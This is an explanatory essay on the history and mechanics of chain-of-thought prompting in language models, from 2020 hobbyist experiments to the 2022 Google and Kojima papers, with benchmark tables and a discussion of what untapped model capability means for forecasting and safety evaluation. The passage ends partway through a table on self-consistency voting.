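# Chain-of-thought prompting, its effect on language model capabilities, and what it means for forecasting and safety assessment

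## How a language model answers, and what written steps change

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The user either shows the model a few worked solutions or tells it to think step by step, without changing the model itself. This raised scores substantially on arithmetic word problems and other questions that take several steps. In the experiments that made the technique famous, it more than doubled the largest models' scores on one test. Hobbyists were already prompting models this way in 2020. Researchers at Google named and tested the method in 2022, and since 2024 the leading developers have trained models to write such steps by default.

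OpenAI's GPT-3, the first model that could do this, was released about eighteen months before chain-of-thought prompting became widely known. During that time, the usual tests of multi-step problems understated what the model could do with a different prompt. That is why the episode interests people who forecast AI progress or judge whether a model is safe to release.

### One token at a time

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each of which may be a short word, part of a longer one, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text. The software around it picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of fifty tokens takes fifty runs.

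GPT-3 is a convenient example because its developers published its dimensions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that are adjusted during training) arranged in 96 layers. To produce one token, the computation passes through all 96 layers once, in order, whether the token completes a nursery rhyme or gives the result of a long sum. A longer text takes somewhat more computation, because the layers also draw on the earlier tokens, but the number of layers stays the same. So if the very next token has to be the answer, the model can do no more successive steps of computation for a hard question than for an easy one.

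Written steps get around this limit. The model makes another pass through its layers for each token it writes before the answer, and each later pass takes the tokens already written as input. Suppose the model has to subtract 20 from 23 and then add 6. Once it has written that the subtraction gives 3, the next pass can start from the 3. Without the written step, one pass would have to do both operations. Theorists later worked out formally which problems a fixed stack of layers cannot solve without written steps.

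One weakness of this arrangement is that wrong steps become input too. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that models of this kind had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that went wrong soon became unrecoverable. The space for steps is also limited. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which had to include the examples, the question and the steps.

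Training compute is the computation a developer uses to set a model's weights, which for GPT-3 meant processing 300 billion tokens of text. Inference compute is the computation the trained model uses to answer each question. Writing out steps increases inference compute but doesn't change the training compute already used. An answer ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much computation to generate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, advances came largely from bigger training runs for about a decade. More of the recent gains have come from letting models work longer on each problem and training them to write out their reasoning.

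### The cafeteria problem

Before GPT-3, people usually got a language model to do a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means changing its weights through further training on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues put examples in the prompt instead. In few-shot prompting, the user writes several questions with their answers, adds a new question, and lets the model continue the text. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction. None of these methods changes the weights. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reasonably interprets this as a form of pattern completion, in which the prompt sets up a pattern and the most likely continuation extends it.

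Even in this plain form, the prompt had a large effect on the score. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, Brown and colleagues measured 14.4% with an instruction alone and 41.5% with examples. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues attribute part of the lower score without examples to the format of the test. Nothing in the prompt showed that the answer had to be exactly one word ending the sentence, so the model gave some of its probability to other sensible continuations.

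Each example in these prompts was a question followed immediately by its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added written reasoning steps between the two. Its best-known illustration begins with a solved problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the question is how many he has now. The ordinary prompt gives only the result, 11, before presenting a new problem. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. How many does it have now? The model's answer is 27.

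The second prompt differs only in the solution to the tennis-ball problem, which now spells out that Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Given the same question about the apples, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9.

The 27 is a direct answer, a final answer with no written steps before it. The two small sums that lead to 9 are a chain of thought. Wei and Zhou (2022) stress in their plain-language account of the work, *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, that researchers had previously obtained such steps by fine-tuning, whereas here a few examples in the prompt were enough. A single pair of outputs picked as an illustration proves very little, and the main evidence for the technique comes from measurements over whole benchmarks.

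A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the answer comes too late to change it. The Safety Report illustrates this with two replies, adapted from real ones, to a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. One reply answers that it is a sugar cube, then defends that choice line by line, at one point explaining that a white cube appears dark once it is in coffee. The other reply comes from a system trained to reason first, so its reasoning could affect its answer. It goes through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean.

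### Three old yardsticks

Much of the evidence about chain of thought comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), introduced MATH, which has 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), by largely the same group, introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

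High scores on these older benchmarks are no longer very informative about a new model, but the tests were once hard. The first models that Hendrycks and colleagues tried on MATH got between 3.0% and 6.9% right, compared with about 40% for a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics and 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Leading models now score over 90% on MMLU, according to the Safety Report, and models from two developers reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

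In the original scoring method for MMLU, the prompt ended with "Answer:" and the researchers took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's choice. The model could not write out any working, so GPT-3's 43.9% is a direct-answer score in every subject, including mathematics. Nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects were scientific or mathematical ones that rely on calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues speculated that the model picked up facts more readily than procedures. That may be so, but a test without written working would tend to produce the same pattern.

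### Ability and score

The same researchers also noticed that GPT-3 could correctly recite the order of operations in arithmetic, including that brackets come first, yet it completed (1 + 1) × 2 with a 3. This wrong answer does not settle whether GPT-3 had the ability to do such sums, because a score records what happened under one set of conditions, while having an ability means succeeding under suitable ones.

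Philosophers have tried to make this exact. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the account in Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) this way: a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The framework also borrows a distinction between competence (having the capability) and performance (successfully showing it), and concludes that a failed performance does not necessarily mean the competence is missing. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that evaluators only observe performance on particular tasks, and have to infer the capability from a variety of results.

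The word "trying" fits a program awkwardly, and the cafeteria problem shows one reason why. The model that wrote 27 was, in any ordinary sense, answering the question. The most accurate description seems to be that it could not do the sum in a single pass but could do it in writing, much as many people can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads. The question "can the model do this?" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how much working the model can write out.

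The worked tennis-ball problem contains no facts about apples and no subtraction, which the cafeteria problem requires. It adds only a demonstration that an answer may begin with some sums. This weakens the objection that the second prompt taught the model something, so that the 9 is evidence about the prompt and the 27 is evidence about the model. The objection still has some force, because Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one it saw in training. It looks weaker still for the zero-shot version, where the prompt contains no worked example.

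Models that reason by default can still score below their ability on tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave recent models far larger token budgets than testers normally allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a medical test, an even larger increase in the limit added 0.3 points. The 12-point gain is slightly inflated because in half the runs the software told the model whether each attempt was right, and a run counted as a success if any attempt was. Without that feedback the gain was about 8 points. The researchers compare testing under the usual limits to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. That comparison seems apt for some tests, though evidently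 not for all.

A low score can understate what a model can do, but a high score can also overstate how useful it is in practice. The questions may have been in the model's training data, or the model may do well on tidy exam problems but badly on the messier work the exam is meant to represent. The Safety Report calls this an "evaluation gap" and treats it as a central difficulty.

### Elicitation and overhang

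Elicitation means getting the best performance a given model can reach, through prompts, tools and light further training. METR (2024), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published example guidelines for it. METR recommends that a score represent the performance likely to be accessible with a plausible amount of elicitation effort, and it includes the chance to reason in a chain of thought in the bare minimum that testers should provide.

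Under METR's guidelines, testers sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. A "spurious" failure has little to do with underlying ability, such as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. METR presents the scheme as informed guesswork and had not tested whether the categories are sound. The cafeteria problem suggests that the scheme could give trouble because the sorting depends on what the tester knows. A careful tester who saw the answer 27 in 2020 would probably have called it a real failure, since no fix was obvious. Two years later, every researcher had access to the fix, and the same mistake looked spurious.

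A capability overhang is ability that an existing model has but that nobody has yet brought out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied the term to both GPT-3 and GPT-4 in a March 2023 remark quoted by Simon Willison (2023). Clark said that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of what GPT-4 could do when they released it, so they could not know all the ways it could be misused. People disagree about whether much of an overhang remains. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad*, one commenter guesses that it has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now train models directly to make full use of their abilities on tasks with checkable answers. The same commenter says that models may still have untapped ability in messier work, where success is hard to check. The size of an overhang is hard to determine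 in advance because measuring it would require techniques that nobody has found yet.

Because a change of prompt can multiply a score, a score from one prompt may understate what a model can do. This matters most to whoever decides on a release, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are published, and users will go on trying new prompts for years after the safety tests are over. It also matters to forecasters, who extrapolate from past scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that published scores combine what the model can do with what the scaffold (the software and prompting around it) lets it do, and that extrapolations from those scores therefore combine the two as well. A forecaster who extrapolated from direct-answer scores in 2021 was projecting the growth of the models and also assuming that nobody would find a better way to prompt them.

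## The discovery of step-by-step answers, 2017 to 2021

Researchers trained models to write out their working several years before anyone prompted a model to do it. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written explanation of the solution, and trained a model to write the explanation before the answer. The model built its explanations from small instructions, each of which wrote a word, copied a number from the question or carried out a calculation. It chose the right option 36.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. The more standard models that the team trained on the same explanations did only slightly better than guessing.

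This approach required people to write tens of thousands of explanations, and the resulting model could handle only one kind of problem. In July 2020, hobbyists found that GPT-3 would write out its working without extra training.

### A wolf deity does arithmetic

When Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, they tested its arithmetic by asking for the result directly. The model added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but multiplied them correctly only 29.2% of the time. On problems such as 9 × (7 + 5), which need two operations on one-digit numbers, it scored 21.3%.

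Few outsiders could try GPT-3. OpenAI kept the weights private and required people to apply for access to its programming interface, or API. The other way to use the model was through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types anything and a language model continues the story. Paying players could choose a version of GPT-3 that the game called Dragon, and they didn't have to use it for the adventure. A post on the forum MetaFilter, *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word*, advises readers to pick a custom scenario, imagine that the conversation they want already exists online, and type the introduction they would expect to find above it.

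*Inner Monologue* (2021), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives the fullest account of what GPT-3's early outside users, Gwern among them, found. GPT-3 failed most multiplication and similar problems when users asked for the answer outright. It could solve them if the user set up a fictional dialogue and led a character to work through the problem step by step.

Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* collects some of the original posts. On the anonymous message board 4chan, players posted exchanges with Holo, a wolf deity from a Japanese fantasy series, and a screenshot of arithmetic done in a scenario about Lilly, a character from a visual novel. On 17 July 2020, the Twitter user kleptid reported that the approach "seems to work" and that GPT-3 could also learn to run through possible answers and check each one. A Hacker News commenter, blixt, recommended getting the model to write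 an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

A language model continues a text in a likely way, and people who write down an answer seldom write down all their working. Gwern speculates that this is why GPT-3 answered immediately unless a prompt steered it elsewhere. A fictional character who patiently explains things to the player makes written steps a more natural continuation. One 4chan poster had roughly the same idea, that a model based on human language needs to be talked to like a person. The remark comes from Reisner's April 2026 article in The Atlantic, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*, as summarised in Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*.

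The most detailed record from 2020 is Zachary Robertson's forum post *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*. Robertson wanted GPT-3, running inside AI Dungeon, to add up a list of numbers. He first asked it how to do this and questioned it until it produced a workable plan, then split the plan between two separate sessions. One session took the first number off the list and returned the rest, and the other kept a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the model gave the correct totals of 9, 12, 16 and 21, though Robertson twice made it try again because it had not given an answer.

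Robertson openly reported the failures. GPT-3 once added 0 and 4 and got 5. Asked for 455 plus 38, it answered 483 and wrote that it had remembered to carry, though the sum is 493. Later it gave 1241 for 115 plus 23. Robertson thought that anyone patient with an hour to spare could reproduce the results, but a reader with a paid account pasted in the same opening question and got a suggestion to use a function called recursive_sum(). Another commenter worried that the most impressive demonstrations would be the ones where it is hardest to see how much of the work the human is doing. That seems true of this one, since Robertson designed the split and moved the numbers between the sessions. The method is closely related to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes all the steps in one go.

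None of this gives a success rate. People post screenshots of what worked, and one of Robertson's commenters recommended regenerating an answer until a good one appeared, which might take many attempts. At least one score does exist from the period. Gwern's directory includes a 2020 prompt by Brockman that reached 69% on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues had reported about 49%, no better than chance. But the test measures vocabulary, so the improvement is little evidence about arithmetic.

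### Three papers in 2021

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that a prompt should have the model reason before giving a verdict, and suggested the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They also recommended naming a well-known figure or a type of character, such as a teacher, to convey what kind of answer is wanted, which is roughly what the AI Dungeon players had been doing.

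However, they measured performance on translation. They found that the ten-example prompt Brown and colleagues had used for French worked less well than labelling one line "French" and the next "English", so the published scores had understated GPT-3's ability to translate. They illustrated the step-splitting sentence with a simple worked example but gave no benchmark score for it. A reader in February 2021 could have learned the zero-shot version of the technique from this paper, but not how much it helped.

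In October 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, along with a way to get more correct answers from a model that writes out its solutions. They first fine-tuned a model, the generator, on the worked solutions in the training set so that it would write solutions in the same style. The generator can write many different solutions to one problem because the software that picks each token can choose at random among the likely ones. They had it write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final number. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those marks. For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions, the verifier estimates how likely each is to be right, and the system submits the one with the highest estimate.

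The system solved 55% of the problems, nearly twice as many as a fine-tuned GPT-3 without a verifier, according to the OpenAI summary reproduced in Gwern's directory. A small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on the same kind of problems. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that adding the verifier improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But training counted a solution as correct if it reached the right number, even through bad reasoning. The score also began to fall when the generator wrote more than about 400 solutions per problem, presumably because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

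A smaller experiment in the same paper matters more to the history of chain of thought. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to write its working and then the answer, and it scored 20.6%. When they fine-tuned it to give only the answer, it scored 5.2%. The difference is a clean measure of how much written steps helped on word problems, though for a model trained to write them.

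Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) came closest to the later technique of chain-of-thought prompting in *Show Your Work*, which appeared at the end of November. They had the model write its intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the answer, and tried this on three tasks. For long addition, the scratchpad recorded each digit and each carry. For evaluating a polynomial, it recorded the value of each term. For predicting what a short Python program would do, it recorded the variables after every line the program executed.

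The polynomial task shows the effect of training and prompting separately:

| Polynomial evaluation (Nye and colleagues) | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt only | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the task | 31.8% | 50.7% |

The upper row is effectively chain-of-thought prompting, and it more than doubled the score. But 20.1% is still poor, and the fine-tuned model did far better, so a reader could easily have concluded that getting useful steps required training. The tasks were also artificial, each with a fixed procedure that the model could follow line by line in the scratchpad. Nye and colleagues had not shown that a model would work out its own steps for a problem stated in ordinary English.

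### Who was first

Some retellings that followed The Atlantic's article give the wrong dates. Nolan, in *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did*, dates the AI Dungeon players' discovery to 2022 and the Google paper to January 2024. AI Prompt Packs' *How 4chan Gamers Discovered AI Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google* dates them to 2022 and 2023. Kleptid's posts are from July 2020, and Wei and colleagues at Google released their paper in January 2022, so the gap was about eighteen months.

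Virtual Uncle's *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google’s Research Team Did* gets both of those dates right but places Robertson's post in mid 2021. Gwern lists it under 2020, and according to Lara Translate, Robertson presented the work in September 2020. Virtual Uncle also alleges that Google quietly softened a claim to be first after people complained, but does not show the old and new passages side by side. Wei and colleagues credit Ling's team and Cobbe's with earlier work on written steps. They claimed two new contributions, which were getting the steps from a prompt and measuring the result widely.

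The surviving posts are good evidence that people were publicly getting GPT-3 to work through arithmetic by mid-July 2020. They don't show who did it first, because the 4chan posters were anonymous and others may have had the same success in private. Gwern's directory runs from newest to oldest and lists the 4chan threads below kleptid's tweets, which suggests that the threads came slightly earlier. Robertson called the idea "un-original" even then, and now seems to remember little about it, according to Lara Translate.

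Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when it built GPT-3, doubts that there was a single discovery. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he writes that chain of thought appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people inside OpenAI had discussed it before training the model. He also points to his own 2016 proposal, in which models would solve harder problems by using chain of thought and breaking tasks into parts.

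Gwern, by contrast, stresses that nobody predicted the finding. Users discovered it by experimenting after the release, and others later rediscovered it repeatedly, first the volunteer research group EleutherAI and then several academic teams. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI's staff had the idea but did not know how well GPT-3 could carry it out. Brown and colleagues do not report testing this. However, the evidence for the internal discussions is a passing remark Christiano made from memory three years later, and Gwern, an early promoter of the discovery, is not a neutral witness either.

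### Why so few people noticed

Christiano argues that the idea failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and because the technique did not yet work very well. (He was arguing that such discoveries depend little on any one person, which bears on a 2023 dispute over whether the delay slowed AI progress.) Robertson's transcripts support the second reason. The method needed an hour of coaxing to add four small numbers, and a reader with a paid account could not repeat the result, so it would have looked like a curiosity. Cobbe's team worked at the company with the best access to GPT-3 and still trained a model to write its steps instead of prompting for them, which also fits the second reason.

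Access also mattered because, according to Gwern, the technique only starts to work at more than 80 billion parameters. GPT-2, the largest model OpenAI had made freely available, has 1.5 billion, and the largest EleutherAI had released by the end of 2021 has 6 billion. A university researcher who tried the technique on a model they could download would probably have seen no benefit, and might reasonably have dismissed it.

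Lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because Google had large models of its own, including the 137-billion-parameter model on which Nye and colleagues ran their polynomial prompts. The hobbyists had not provided a measured result that would catch researchers' attention. Older collections of word problems existed in 2020, but nobody seems to have tested the fictional-character prompts on one of them and published the score. GSM8K, the set of word problems on which the gain would become famous, was not released until October 2021, and Wei and colleagues released their results three months later.

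## The experiments of 2022 and why the technique was accepted

Wei and colleagues expanded the Google paper during 2022. The first version, in January, covered only LaMDA, a family of Google models with up to 137 billion parameters. They added PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, in the second version and GPT-3 in the third. Later they added Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, and UL2, a smaller Google model that anyone could download. Even in the final version, LaMDA solves only 14.3% of the GSM8K word problems with written steps, and the high scores that people quote from the paper come from the models added later.

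### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues wrote short solutions to eight easy word problems. One asks how many cars are in a parking lot that had 3 when 2 more arrived, and another asks how many chocolates two sisters with 32 and 42 have left after eating 35. The same eight examples preceded every question in four arithmetic benchmarks. A fifth benchmark, AQuA, is multiple choice, so the team used four examples from AQuA's training data instead. For comparison, they also tested ordinary few-shot prompts, in which the examples gave only the answers. The software always picked the most likely next token, so each model made one attempt at each question.

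The results on GSM8K, from the paper's own tables, were as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |
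| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest PaLM more than tripled its score, and reached 58.6% when a calculator program redid its arithmetic. The previous record was 55%, set by Cobbe's team with a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a verifier. Without the calculator, PaLM's lead was only about 25 of the 1,319 test problems, and PaLM has three times as many parameters as GPT-3, so the new record means little in itself. GPT-3 with written steps did not beat the previous record. It is more impressive that eight examples, which a person could write in an hour or so, did about as well as a large training project.

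### Larger models and harder problems

For most of the small models, writing out steps lowered the GSM8K score. Wei and colleagues conclude that the technique helps only at around 100 billion parameters, but in their own table the 62-billion-parameter PaLM already tripled its score. The threshold also varied with the task. Even the smallest PaLM improved from 55.1% to 75.2% at judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. The figure of 100 billion is a fair rule of thumb for arithmetic in the models of 2022, but probably not much more. Researchers went on to debate whether such abilities really appear suddenly as models grow.

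The small models tended to write fluent but illogical steps. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted the wire's length to 48 inches and correctly answered 8. The team read 45 of the 62-billion-parameter model's errors and attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question and 18 to a single missing step. The largest model fixed a substantial share of both kinds. Small models also often rambled without giving an answer that the scoring program could read, so formatting may explain part of their loss of accuracy.

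The technique helped most on problems that take several steps. MAWPS, an older collection of word problems, is divided into subsets by difficulty. On problems with one operation, such as adding 7 bottle caps to 7, GPT-3 fell slightly from 90.9% to 88.8% and the largest PaLM stayed at 94.1%. On MultiArith, the subset that requires several operations, GPT-3 rose from 33.8% to 91.7% and PaLM from 42.2% to 94.7%.

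Part of this contrast is a ceiling effect, because a model that already scores 94% has little room to improve. But GPT-3 also lost two points on a subset of simple addition and subtraction problems where it had started at 83.3%. This fits the earlier account of how these models compute: if one pass through the layers is enough to solve a problem, writing out the steps helps little and gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

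### Beyond arithmetic

Wei and colleagues also tested the technique on questions that depend on everyday knowledge, with mixed results. With chain-of-thought prompting, the largest PaLM model's score rose from 49.0% to 65.3% at working out dates, and from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether sentences about sports were plausible. An unaided sports enthusiast scored 84% on the sports task. PaLM also improved on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions combine several facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. But on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test that seldom takes more than one step, it gained less than two points, and GPT-3 dropped from 79.5% to 73.5%.

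Two artificial tasks gave the largest gains. In one, the model must join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The largest PaLM got this right 7.6% of the time when it answered directly and almost always when it wrote down each letter first. In the other, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after some people have flipped it and others have not. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA on this task from chance level to 99.6%.

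The team calls these toy tasks because the examples in the prompt already give the whole procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new names. Their harder version is better evidence. With examples of two-word names in the prompt, PaLM still got 63.0% of four-word names right, while direct answers failed, so the model was extending the procedure to some degree as well as copying it.

### Equations, dots and late explanations

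A worked solution is longer than a bare answer, contains an equation, and mentions relevant facts. Wei and colleagues tested each of these possible explanations for the technique's effect separately with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see whether the effect remains. The table gives scores for the largest LaMDA model.

| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters |
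|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 7.2% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% | 77.5% |

Writing only an equation before the answer gave about half the gain on MAWPS and none on GSM8K, so the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting doesn't come simply from writing down the right sum. The equation probably failed to help on GSM8K because its harder questions are difficult to turn into an equation in one step. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping pong game and 25% more in the next 20. Limited to an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. When it reasoned in words, it worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in total. The mistaken equation also equals 9, so the model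 had both misread the question and miscalculated its own sum.

The experiment with dots tested whether extra computation alone helps. The model wrote one dot for each character in the equation that would solve the problem, and its performance did not improve. This rules out the idea that an ordinary model benefits from extra tokens regardless of their content. The result is limited, however, because an equation is much shorter than a full written solution, so the dots gave the model less extra computation, and it had not been trained to use them. Later work returned to this question with other kinds of filler text.

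In the remaining test, the examples gave the answer before the reasoning, and the whole gain disappeared. If worked solutions helped only by helping the model recall relevant knowledge, their position should hardly matter. This seems the most informative of the ablations, because the prompt contained much the same material in a different order, and it is good evidence that the answer depends on the steps before it. The last-letter task provides more convincing evidence than GSM8K, where all the alternatives scored so low that a small benefit would be hard to see.

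### Other writers, other examples

Few-shot prompts were considered sensitive to small changes. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reordering the examples could move GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4% in classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They therefore had two more members of the team write their own solutions to the eight problems. LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with these solutions, compared with 14.3% with the original set. It scored 11.1% with deliberately terse solutions, and between 12.6% and 12.7% with three sets of eight problems solved by crowd workers who had helped build GSM8K. All of these scores are well above the 6.5% for direct answers, so the gain did not depend on one person's wording.

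The wording still mattered for some tasks. On the coin flips, LaMDA's score ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the examples. In preliminary experiments, the team tried to get models to reverse a list of five items. Two team members could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, they would presumably have reported that the models could not do it.

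The team also read 100 of LaMDA's GSM8K solutions, half with correct final answers and half with wrong ones. Nearly all the solutions with correct answers were sound, though the main text counts two that reached the right answer by chance and an appendix counts one. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many remain. The model worked out that each group has 12 penguins and stopped there, which gave the right answer only because the number remaining is also 12.

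Of the 50 solutions with wrong answers, 46% were close to correct, with an arithmetic slip, a number in the wrong place or a single missing step. The other 54% had serious misunderstandings, and some were incoherent. LaMDA got about six in seven GSM8K problems wrong, so most of its solutions were flawed. The sound ones are also less reassuring than they seem, because a model seldom reaches the right number by luck. Wei and colleagues warn that lucky guesses are much more likely when there are only a few possible answers.

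### "Let's think step by step"

In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model could do without the worked examples. Their method prompts the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out its reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the model's reasoning, then adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that the model continues with a number. They used "Let's think step by step" for 12 sets of questions and tried 17 models, most often text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and that Wei and colleagues had also used.

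Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the score on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight examples that showed only the answers gave 33.8% and 15.6%. Eight worked solutions did better than the sentence, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but they have to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues used worked examples from a multiple-choice commonsense test instead, the MultiArith score was 27.0%.

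They also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, including these:

| Phrase after the question | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| No phrase | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

"Let's think step by step" produced about eight more correct answers out of 600 than the single word "First," so its exact wording isn't special. All the phrases that worked led the model to begin a solution. The sentence about splitting the problem into steps came from Reynolds and McDonell in 2021, but it had no benchmark score until this experiment.

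The sentence did not help with commonsense questions. The score on StrategyQA rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but only because of how the researchers had asked for the direct answer. The 12.7% is far below what guessing would give on yes-or-no questions, and when they ended the direct prompt with the plainer "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without writing any steps. The same change on MultiArith raised the score for direct answers only to 22.7%, so the gain there was real.

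In an appendix, Kojima and colleagues report a result that matters more for the history of the technique than any of these. They tested the original GPT-3, without the later training, on the MultiArith problems. It solved 8.1% when given eight examples with bare answers, 44.3% when given eight with worked solutions, and 19.0% when given the step-by-step sentence and no examples. The hobbyists of 2020 never measured a success rate, and this is the closest available substitute. Anyone with access to GPT-3 and the right eight examples could already have achieved a fivefold improvement on these problems. Wei and colleagues conclude more generally that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a large model can do.

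The same appendix supports the earlier explanation of why few academics noticed. GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model that researchers could download at the end of 2021, scored 2.7% on MultiArith without the sentence and 2.5% with it.

### Forty attempts and a vote

In these experiments the model had one attempt at each question, so an early mistake could ruin the answer. In March 2022, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple remedy in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. As in the work of Cobbe's team, the model writes many different solutions to each question, in this case 40. The most common final answer is then selected. The idea is that many lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers.

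In one of their examples, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. PaLM's single most likely solution subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. Two randomly sampled solutions gave the correct answer, 25. The votes below are invented to show how a larger tally might work.

| Final answer | How a solution could reach it | Votes out of 10 |
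|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60 − 20 − 15 | 4 |
| 40 | 60 − 20, ignoring the second stop | 3 |
| 45 | 60 − 15, ignoring the first stop | 2 |
| 35 | 20 + 15 | 1 |

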